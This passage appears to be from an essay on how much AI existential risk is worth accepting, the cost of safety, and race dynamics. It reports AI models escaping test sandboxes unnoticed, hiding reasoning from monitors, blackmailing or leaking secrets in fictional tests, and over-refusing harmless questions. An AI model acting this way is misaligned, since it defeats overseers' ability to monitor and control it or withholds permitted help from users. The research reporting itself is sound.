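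### How much risk faster growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society deciding how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a proportion g and brings a probability δ that everyone dies. For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and any survivors keep their new standard of living for good. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Running the AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as

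δ·v ≤ g.

The left side is the expected loss, and the right side is the gain. Both apply to everyone and last indefinitely, so population size and the weight given to the future cancel out.

American policymakers value a typical life at around $10 million, or about $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two yearly figures, is about 6. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The expected loss is then 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and the society shouldn't run the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

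A society that goes ahead must also decide when to stop. As people get richer, an extra dollar is worth less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars, so v rises until the risk is no longer worth taking. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

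In the example with a 1% risk, the society should stop when v reaches g ÷ δ, which is 10. The variable c is consumption as a multiple of today's level.

- If γ is 1, v = 6 + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. It reaches 10 when c is about 55. Getting there at 10% a year takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 33%.
- If γ is 2, v = 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is about 1.57, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

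How much someone thinks a second car or a bigger house improves life can change the extinction risk they would accept from one in three to one in 25. Jones also notes that people on low incomes would have more to gain from the gamble than rich people, because an extra dollar is worth more to them.

### Longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption grows at 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and people may also live twice as long. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting in each case.

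| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already fairly near it. Infinite wealth therefore justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. An extra century of living adds to the same total well-being that extinction would cut short, so it can justify a far larger risk of extinction.

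The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mostly on a forecast about medicine. The cut-offs near 30% assume that people can live longer only by accepting the risk. If ordinary research, or AI too weak to threaten anyone, could provide half of the improvement, the other half alone would have to justify the risk.

The model also allows only two choices, AI now or AI never, while most people who want a pause hope to build advanced AI later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research can still lower the risk. Tom Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds growth without AI to the simple model and lets society pause. Ordinary growth weakens the case for taking a large risk, because people still get richer without AI. Houlden's first calculations of the best pause contained a coding error, and in the corrected version some pauses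 are worthwhile.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would reject this assumption. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also ends everything people have built, would need lower cut-offs.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Besides accepting or refusing a fixed risk, a society can pay to lower it. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) again values a life at $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person. If the risk is spread over the next two decades, that could justify spending around 5% of GDP every year.

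Jones defends the figure by comparing it with the response to Covid, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion a year, far more than anyone now spends on AI safety.

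These sums depend on what the spending achieves, as Jones says. If all of it removed only a tenth of a 1% risk, that reduction would be worth $10,000 per person in total, or $500 a year for twenty years. The result still matters for the dispute over drastic measures, because it gives governments a reason to take a 1% risk very seriously without first asking whether bombing is justified.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. If so, concern about extinction depends less on unusual moral views. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, sometimes base the case for prevention on the number of people yet to be born. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive, which democratic governments can't demand.

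### When faster growth could make the world safer

Jones's models assume that a society without AI faces no risk of extinction, but society already has nuclear weapons and may soon face engineered pandemics. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, argue that in such a world, faster technological progress can lower the total risk.

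Part of their argument is that faster progress can reduce risk by shortening the time spent in danger. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage of technology that lasts 100 years, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of a catastrophe during that stage is about 9.5%. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last 50 years and the chance would be about 4.9%. If progress stopped halfway through, the danger would continue indefinitely. The chance of catastrophe would reach 63% after a thousand years and keep rising toward certainty.

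This helps only if a safer stage lies ahead, and the other part of their argument gives a reason to expect one. Rich people give up consumption for safety more readily than poor people do, for the reason that makes v rise in Jones's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the yearly risk as

δ = k·A^α·x^β.

Here A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they do consume, with the rest given up for safety. The constant k sets the overall level of danger, α measures how strongly technology raises it, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. If technology doubles and people consume the same amount as before, x halves. With α = 1 and β = 2, the yearly risk is then multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it falls by half.

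A poor society adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive because it badly needs the income. Once it is rich enough, it starts to spend heavily on safety, so the risk rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some also see it in pollution. In one simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the risk is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and civilization has a 65% chance of surviving for the long term. Jumping ahead by ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

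In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) go further and conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, consumption and safety don't trade off, because society can have more of both by growing faster.

### Where that result fails

The result depends on several assumptions, most of which are harder to defend for AI. One is that acceleration is balanced, speeding up protective technologies as much as dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve only with calendar time, so speeding up everything else turns a fair chance of survival into certain catastrophe. A race to build more capable AI looks more like this example than like balanced growth, unless AI speeds up safety research just as much.

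β must also be larger than α for safety spending to keep up. Otherwise, people can hold the danger down only by giving up ever more of what they have. γ must be above 1, or the wish for safety grows too slowly and a catastrophe eventually happens whatever the speed of progress. The simulation uses a γ of 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner take as a central estimate from economic research. In Jones's example with a 1% yearly risk, that value would justify running the AI for about eight years, with an 8% chance of extinction.

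The assumption that matters most for AI is whether the danger is state risk or transition risk. State risk comes from living with a technology, as people have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, while transition risk comes from developing a new one. Going through a dangerous stage twice as fast halves the time spent there, which halves the state risk. For transition risk, suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). The total stays the same if ζ is 1, because society takes the same risks sooner, and doubles if ζ is 2.

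Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that heavier spending on safety can offset some of this. But someone who fears that the first superintelligence will kill everyone is worried about a transition, and reaching it sooner does not make it safer. Rushing could easily make it more dangerous by leaving researchers less time to prepare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that when all the danger comes from new developments, stopping development entirely is safest.

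Some readers have missed these limits. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, treats the paper as a rebuttal to calls for a pause and concludes that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But the paper's mathematical case is against permanent stagnation, whereas a pause is temporary. At a risk of 0.1% a year, pausing all technology for a decade would lower the simulated chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points. If the pause halved a 10% risk from AI, it would reduce that risk by five percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since severe regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world in their model safer.

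The argument also depends on the time horizon. A reader quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that it breaks down if the peak of danger ahead is high enough. Over an infinite future, it holds however high the peak is, because staying at today's level of risk eventually leads to extinction anyway. But the reader has a point for people who care mainly about the next two centuries. If today's risk is 0.01% a year, staying at that level for 200 years carries a risk of about 2%, which is better than speeding through a peak that carries 20%.

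### Why learning can favor slower adoption

Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a technology is. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, study this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), which models how fast businesses should adopt AI once it has been built. They suppose that each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will eventually turn out to have very harmful uses. If that disaster is coming, it has a chance λ of arriving in any given year. When it arrives, each sector that has switched has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

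In their example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. A sector that switches today faces a yearly chance of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of getting stuck with a harmful technology. It should switch only if the extra output is worth more than 0.5% of the loss that would follow. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to start with the sectors where harm would be smallest and switch the others as the evidence improves.

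In this model, a better technology can justify slower adoption. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, sectors should take about 40 years to adopt it fully. If it grows at 3.8%, they should take almost 60. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the harm grows as the technology improves. With future losses discounted at 4% a year, a permanent harm that starts at $1 a year and grows at 2.6% has a present cost of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about $71. If the harm grows at 3.8%, the present cost is $500. The benefits grow in the same way, but most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them.

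If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster, though still gradual, adoption. Either way, Acemoglu and Lensman expect unregulated companies to adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. For instance, a social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that damages a democracy.

They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, early trials in a few sectors would be worth some risk. The reasoning has a deeper problem when applied to extinction, because in this model society survives the disaster and can abandon the technology in any sector that isn't locked into using it. Also, years without a disaster are evidence of safety only if a dangerous technology would probably have revealed the danger by then.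 An AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would also cause no disaster in those years.

### The cost of delay to future people

Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* considers how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies. Every year of delay wastes the energy of stars that might have supported them, and Bostrom estimated that even a second's delay loses trillions of possible lives. He still concluded that preventing extinction matters more than speed, because extinction would waste the whole future and delay only a little of it.

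If the future could last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1% of it, and cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save the same amount in expectation. So someone who wants to maximize total well-being, regardless of when it occurs or who experiences it, would accept a delay of up to about ten million years for that cut in risk. By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by at least a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

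Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks instead what would be best for people now alive, almost all of whom will die within a century. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. People have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured aging, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it immediately, rather than never, lengthens the average life if

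(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

This result comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to 33%. The calculation also leaves out the dread most people feel about an early death. Bostrom says few people would stake their lives on a coin flip that might double the years they have left. In later versions of the model, he accounts for this and for a preference for benefits that come soon.

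He also models a choice of launch date instead of a choice between launching now and never. He converts the average remaining life of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year, so 2.5% of the people who might have been saved die during each year of waiting. Suppose the risk from launching is 20% and a year of research would lower it to 18%. The chance of a safe launch rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, so waiting just breaks even. If the risk would fall from 50% to 45%, the gain is 10% and waiting is clearly worthwhile. If it would fall from 5% to 4.5%, the gain is only about 0.5% and waiting is not worthwhile.

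For short delays, this makes waiting look more harmful than it is. If 1 in 40 people died each year, there would be 200 million deaths annually, more than three times the actual number. The real death rate is about 0.8% a year, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, the year of research that lowered the risk from 20% to 18% would be well worth the delay.

Bostrom's conclusions are less reckless than one might expect from the 97% figure. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, when researchers can study the system itself. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and leaves open whether competing companies would hold back at that point.

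### Why the two framings disagree

The two arguments are consistent because they count different people. An impersonal view includes everyone who might live, so a delay loses only a tiny part of the total value. A person-affecting view includes only people who already exist, and those who die during the delay miss the benefits entirely. Bostrom hasn't simply changed his mind. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, already notes that the person-affecting view favors speed.

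Bostrom's new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, still angered people who fear extinction. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in the online discussion of his paper that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, only as one part of a more plausible mixed view. He had also planned to analyze the best timing from an impersonal perspective, but set that aside because the paper was already so long.

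Both views have uncomfortable implications. The person-affecting view provides no direct objection to a policy that left everyone now alive happy but ended humanity afterwards. Under the impersonal view, living people should give up a cure for aging, and perhaps their lives, for the sake of people who, if the plan fails, will never exist and so will miss nothing. Someone who gives some weight to both views will favor a much longer delay than Bostrom's 2026 figures suggest, unless they give future people almost no weight, because the number of possible future people is so large. This brings back the problem of letting tiny quantities multiplied by vast ones decide everything.

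But caring about the future doesn't always favor caution. If other technologies threaten extinction and AI could protect against them, a long delay also endangers future generations. Jones found another exception, which arises when AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk toward zero. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation enjoys the longer lives too. Part of that increase comes from the model's fixed birth rates, which mean that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

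### How productive safety research is

All these calculations of delay need a figure for how much a year of research improves safety, and nobody has measured it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around this unknown. In the model, a regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of losing control of AI will never exceed about 1%, and that no advance will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead. The figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, the group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed.

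In this scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so research must halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a lab puts all its computing power into safety, so the research takes about 17 months in all. Development takes 18 months at full speed and can be delayed by up to 12, which allows at most 30 months. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, it will take longer than 30 months, and no policy can keep both promises.

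One plan starts with safety research alone, then follows the original path of development after a delay. Because the lab's computing power quadruples every year, after a year's wait it can develop new models at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. Gan estimates that, at the lowest productivity of safety research for which this plan works, one version cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These estimates are only as reliable as the judgments behind them, but they show that risk can fall a lot without giving up most of AI's benefits, provided that safety research works reasonably well.

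### Rivals and disagreement over the risk

In Gan's model, the rival is only a deadline, and most of the other models have no rival. They assume a single planner who chooses for everyone. In a 2016 model of competing teams by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adding teams can raise the danger, and so can letting them know more about each other's progress. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. For example, a dying billionaire might gain more from an early launch than the average person would.

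Competition may also keep societies from spending more on safety as they grow richer. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early version of Aschenbrenner's model, argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technologies however much they consume. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear weapons while they were growing richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the further possibility that an AI's values might be locked in before people recognize the danger, so that spending on safety comes too late.

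The models also leave out what it would take to carry out the policies they imply. Jones's planner can switch AI off at no cost and without risking a war.

The planner has only one estimate of the risk, but people who disagree about the risk can use the same model and reach opposite conclusions. With γ at 2 and no gain in lifespan, Jones's cut-off for 10% growth is about 5%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% should want AI to proceed, and someone who puts it at 10% should want it stopped. If AI doubles lifespans, the cut-off rises to 29% and both should want AI to proceed, unless waiting would make it safer. They would then have to agree on how much safer, and on who should bear the losses from waiting. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more to lose from a delay than the young do.

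## Whether making AI models safer costs capability or backfires

Economic models have to assume how much developers lose by making AI safer, but researchers have measured part of that loss in existing AI systems. They train a model to behave better, then check whether it has become worse at anything else. The capability, money or time that a developer loses by making a model safer is called the alignment tax. The smaller it is, the more companies will probably make their models safer without a law requiring it.

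### From InstructGPT to reasoning models

An early and well-known case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to give answers that human raters preferred. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the new model did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text, and the raters liked the answers just as much. The tests also covered little of what customers did with the model, and the training improved the product for people who wanted it to follow instructions.

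Newer models reason at length in writing before they answer, and safety training can disrupt this. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model already trained to reason. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a refusal. In one version, DirectRefusal, a short, fixed line of thought came before each refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the examples contained long reasoning. The table shows the model's average accuracy on three math and science tests and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

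| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more likely to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated those answers, but it also erased all of the model's gains in reasoning. SafeChain reduced reasoning less but left more harmful answers. On a second model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on a hard science test by only one point, but a third model lost eight points and became no safer.

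These losses are large, but the method was crude. A model trained on the same short thought a thousand times may learn both to refuse and to stop thinking. The measure of harm was also crude, since one of the requests a safe model was supposed to refuse was for the f-word in Spanish.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, got much better results by changing the training itself. Each training step moves a model's internal numbers slightly in a direction that improves some score. Let g_s be the direction that improves safety and g_r the direction that improves reasoning. When the two conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety step:

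g = g_s − (g_s·g_r ÷ |g_r|²) g_r.

In a hypothetical model with only two numbers, reasoning improves when the second number goes up. The safety step would raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 1, making reasoning worse. The corrected step raises the first number and leaves the second unchanged.

In a model with seven billion such numbers, the average safety score rose from 44 to 93 out of 100, while the average on math, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The score on the harder of two coding tests fell by six points. The researchers also gave the model extra practice in math and coding during safety training, which could have masked a small loss of capability. Still, a loss like the 31 points in *Safety Tax* is clearly avoidable.

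Safety training can also carry over to situations it didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models from Anthropic to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve behavior in separate audits. These results don't measure lost capability, but training that carries over should need less repetition, making it less likely to damage other skills.

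### Needless refusals

Tests of reasoning don't measure how often a model refuses harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, though users notice these refusals at once. Safety training by Sun and colleagues raised their model's refusal rate on such questions from about 5% to 48%. When they added examples of harmless questions with helpful answers, the rate fell to 22%, but the average score on two safety tests also fell, from 99 to 96. So a method that preserves nearly all of a model's reasoning ability can still make it refuse more than four times as many harmless questions.

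The same pattern appears across the industry. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 standard tests, or benchmarks. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones.

That correlation doesn't prove that developers must choose between the two, and some apparent trade-offs come from small samples. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models avoided carrying out harmful tasks with how well they recognized harmless behavior in records of other AI systems. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looks like a clear trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models.

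### The price of readable reasoning

Developers can supervise a model through its written reasoning, which people or another AI can read for signs of bad intentions. For several years this took almost no extra effort, since models had to write out their steps to solve hard problems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that this advantage is weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the changes came faster than they expected.

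A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI had earlier found models surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and took this as good news for monitoring.

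AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The test shows what the model could do when told to escape, but gives little evidence of how often it would try unprompted.

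Keeping reasoning readable does have a drawback, which so far seems to be mainly the extra computing time. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that longer written reasoning is usually easier to monitor. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Publishes Framework Showing Chain‑of‑Thought Monitoring Bests Output‑Only Oversight*, the researchers say that developers can get safer oversight by having models reason more, at a higher cost per answer. For example, if a small model costs a third as much per word as a large one but needs five times as many words to solve the same problem, each of its answers costs two thirds more.

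The loss of capability may come later. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that as models get better at predicting text, the basic skill they learn early in training, they also get better at reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. A developer who insisted on visible reasoning might therefore have to give up some improvements in capability. OpenAI's researchers call their measures imperfect, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent. Better methods have reduced the capability lost to safety training, but the loss from keeping reasoning visible seems likely to grow.

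Readable reasoning can also conflict with other safety methods. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that rewarding a model for safer reasoning might teach it to write reasoning that looks good but no longer reflects how it reached its decision. Even rewarding only the final answers can change the reasoning, because the same model weights often produce both.

### When a safety score measures capability

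A safety benchmark might be measuring capability, so a company that releases a model with better scores for both hasn't necessarily shown that the two go together. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests for this. The researchers collected the scores of several dozen models on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and found the single combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, and they used it to give each model a capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

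| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Favors fewer social stereotypes | 29% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting forbidden answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

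For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They define "safetywashing" as presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, which companies may do for publicity and researchers to win grants.

The mix-up can be hard to see. The Brier score is commonly used to judge whether a model is appropriately confident. It is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09. The second model scores much better because it is more accurate, although both models' confidence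 matches their accuracy exactly. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy gives both a perfect score.

A safety gain can still be valuable when it correlates highly with capability. A more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, as Ren and colleagues accept, and a hospital would benefit from that. But the correlation doesn't show that safety and progress are complements, because that requires separate measures of each. If TruthfulQA mostly measures general ability, a company whose model improves on both TruthfulQA and capability benchmarks has measured one improvement twice. Better evidence would be a safety method that raised a separate measure of safety and also made the model more useful. InstructGPT comes closer to this, although its raters' preferences were largely for helpfulness.

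Later studies have mostly supported the warning. Some of the same researchers built a test that separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Using this test, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Desai and colleagues found that a widely used bias test, often the only one companies report when they release a model, works more like a test of reasoning. One question is whether Maria or John is stronger when the text says only that both go to the gym. A model may choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

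Wang and colleagues studied AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. More knowledgeable models completed more tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but behaved worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44 across 21 models). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers included 40 models, so the relationship may be weak. The researchers also found that on one safety test, a program that labeled everything "unsafe" would have outscored five of 21 models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes more hopefully that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that safety training has reduced agents' weaknesses by more than their growing capability would predict.

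### Whether safety measures postpone a worse disaster

Even a real improvement in safety could do harm if it let people build something more dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her turns a broken ankle into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

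1. A safety failure will certainly occur. The three philosophers suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle about which one to reject, though they think the argument is hard to answer.

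To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a failure this year would kill 10,000 people, and each year's growth in AI's power multiplies the toll by ten. From the seventh year, a failure would kill everyone. With a 50% chance of failure each year, the chance of getting through six years without one is 1.6%. If a safety measure cuts the yearly chance to 25%, that figure rises to 18%. The measure makes failures rarer, but it also makes the first failure about eleven times as likely to kill everyone.

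Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to keep improving, perhaps enough that AI never fails. If the yearly chance of failure in the example starts at 25% and then halves every year, the chance that AI never fails is about 58%. The chance that its first failure kills everyone is about 0.5%, which is lower than with no safety measure. So the argument counts mainly against safety work that makes some progress and then stalls.

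Cappelen and colleagues expect progress on AI safety to stall for three reasons. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Safety also requires a precision that destruction doesn't, so each further step toward perfect safety is harder than the last. And if AI itself helps supply the safeguards, its power to harm may at times exceed its power to protect, and one such period could be enough for a catastrophe. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but they don't make failure certain.

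Another reply is that people can limit the damage from a failure, as a net would if the climber fell. The philosophers answer that safeguards against damage have the same weaknesses as safeguards against failure, and that some damage, such as death, can't be undone. They concede that a measure like handles on the cliff, which both prevents falls and slows them, might be worth having.

Others think the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues regard as a gamble. A more damaging reply uses one of their own examples, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means the first successful attack is larger, but it is plainly right, because the town and the city are lost either way. Likewise, allowing an early AI failure helps only if the shock makes people stop development or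 take much more care. Cappelen and colleagues answer that it might, and that nobody can be sure the later disasters will come. But the case against safety then depends on people learning the right lesson from a disaster, which is hardly certain either.

The argument also applies only to measures that help AI become more powerful. Better training and testing might do this, but a ban on building stronger systems would prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues mention research bans and limits on hardware among the policies that might follow. Anyone convinced by the argument would therefore have less reason to fund safety research and more reason to favor a moratorium.

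### Cheaper safety in a race

Competition can produce a similar result even when failure isn't certain. In the 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its AI is safe. The team with the highest score, skill minus care, builds the AI. Suppose two teams know each other's skill and each thinks losing is as bad as a catastrophe. The weaker team will give up all care if that lets it win, so the stronger team can stay ahead only if its care is no greater than its lead in skill. If that lead is 0.3, the AI has a 30% chance of being safe.

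Now suppose a discovery halves how much care lowers a team's score, so that the score is skill minus half of care. The stronger team can then raise its care to 0.6 without falling behind, and the probability of safety doubles. This happens only because skill is fixed in the model and the teams can't use the discovery to go faster instead.

Robert Trager and colleagues have since studied models in which developers choose their performance as well as their safety, and found that better safety knowledge can fail to reduce the risk or even increase it. A simple version shows why. Two labs choose speeds v and w, and the first lab wins with probability v ÷ (v + w). If it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability v ÷ θ, where a higher θ means better safety methods. The lab wants to maximize its chance of winning safely:

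(v ÷ (v + w)) × (1 − v ÷ θ).

When each lab chooses the best speed for itself given the other's speed, both choose θ ÷ 3. If θ is 30, both run at speed 10 and the risk is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. Suppose researchers then double θ to 60. The risk would fall to 17% if both labs stayed at speed 10, but each can now improve its chances by speeding up. Both settle at speed 20, and the risk returns to 33%. If the labs minded losing less, valuing a rival's safe AI half as much as their own, the risk would be 20%, but better safety methods still wouldn't change it.

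The labs exactly cancel out the improvement because the model makes danger proportional to speed. In reality, they might cancel only part of it, or be unable to speed up because they have no more chips. An agreed speed limit would also keep them from speeding up. If both labs had to stay at speed 10, the better safety methods would halve the risk, so safety research and limits on development can make each other more valuable. Making safety easier could also increase the risk by attracting competitors. In this model, a lab with no rival has no reason to hurry, and its risk is close to zero until a second lab joins.

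### Why safety researchers work with AI companies

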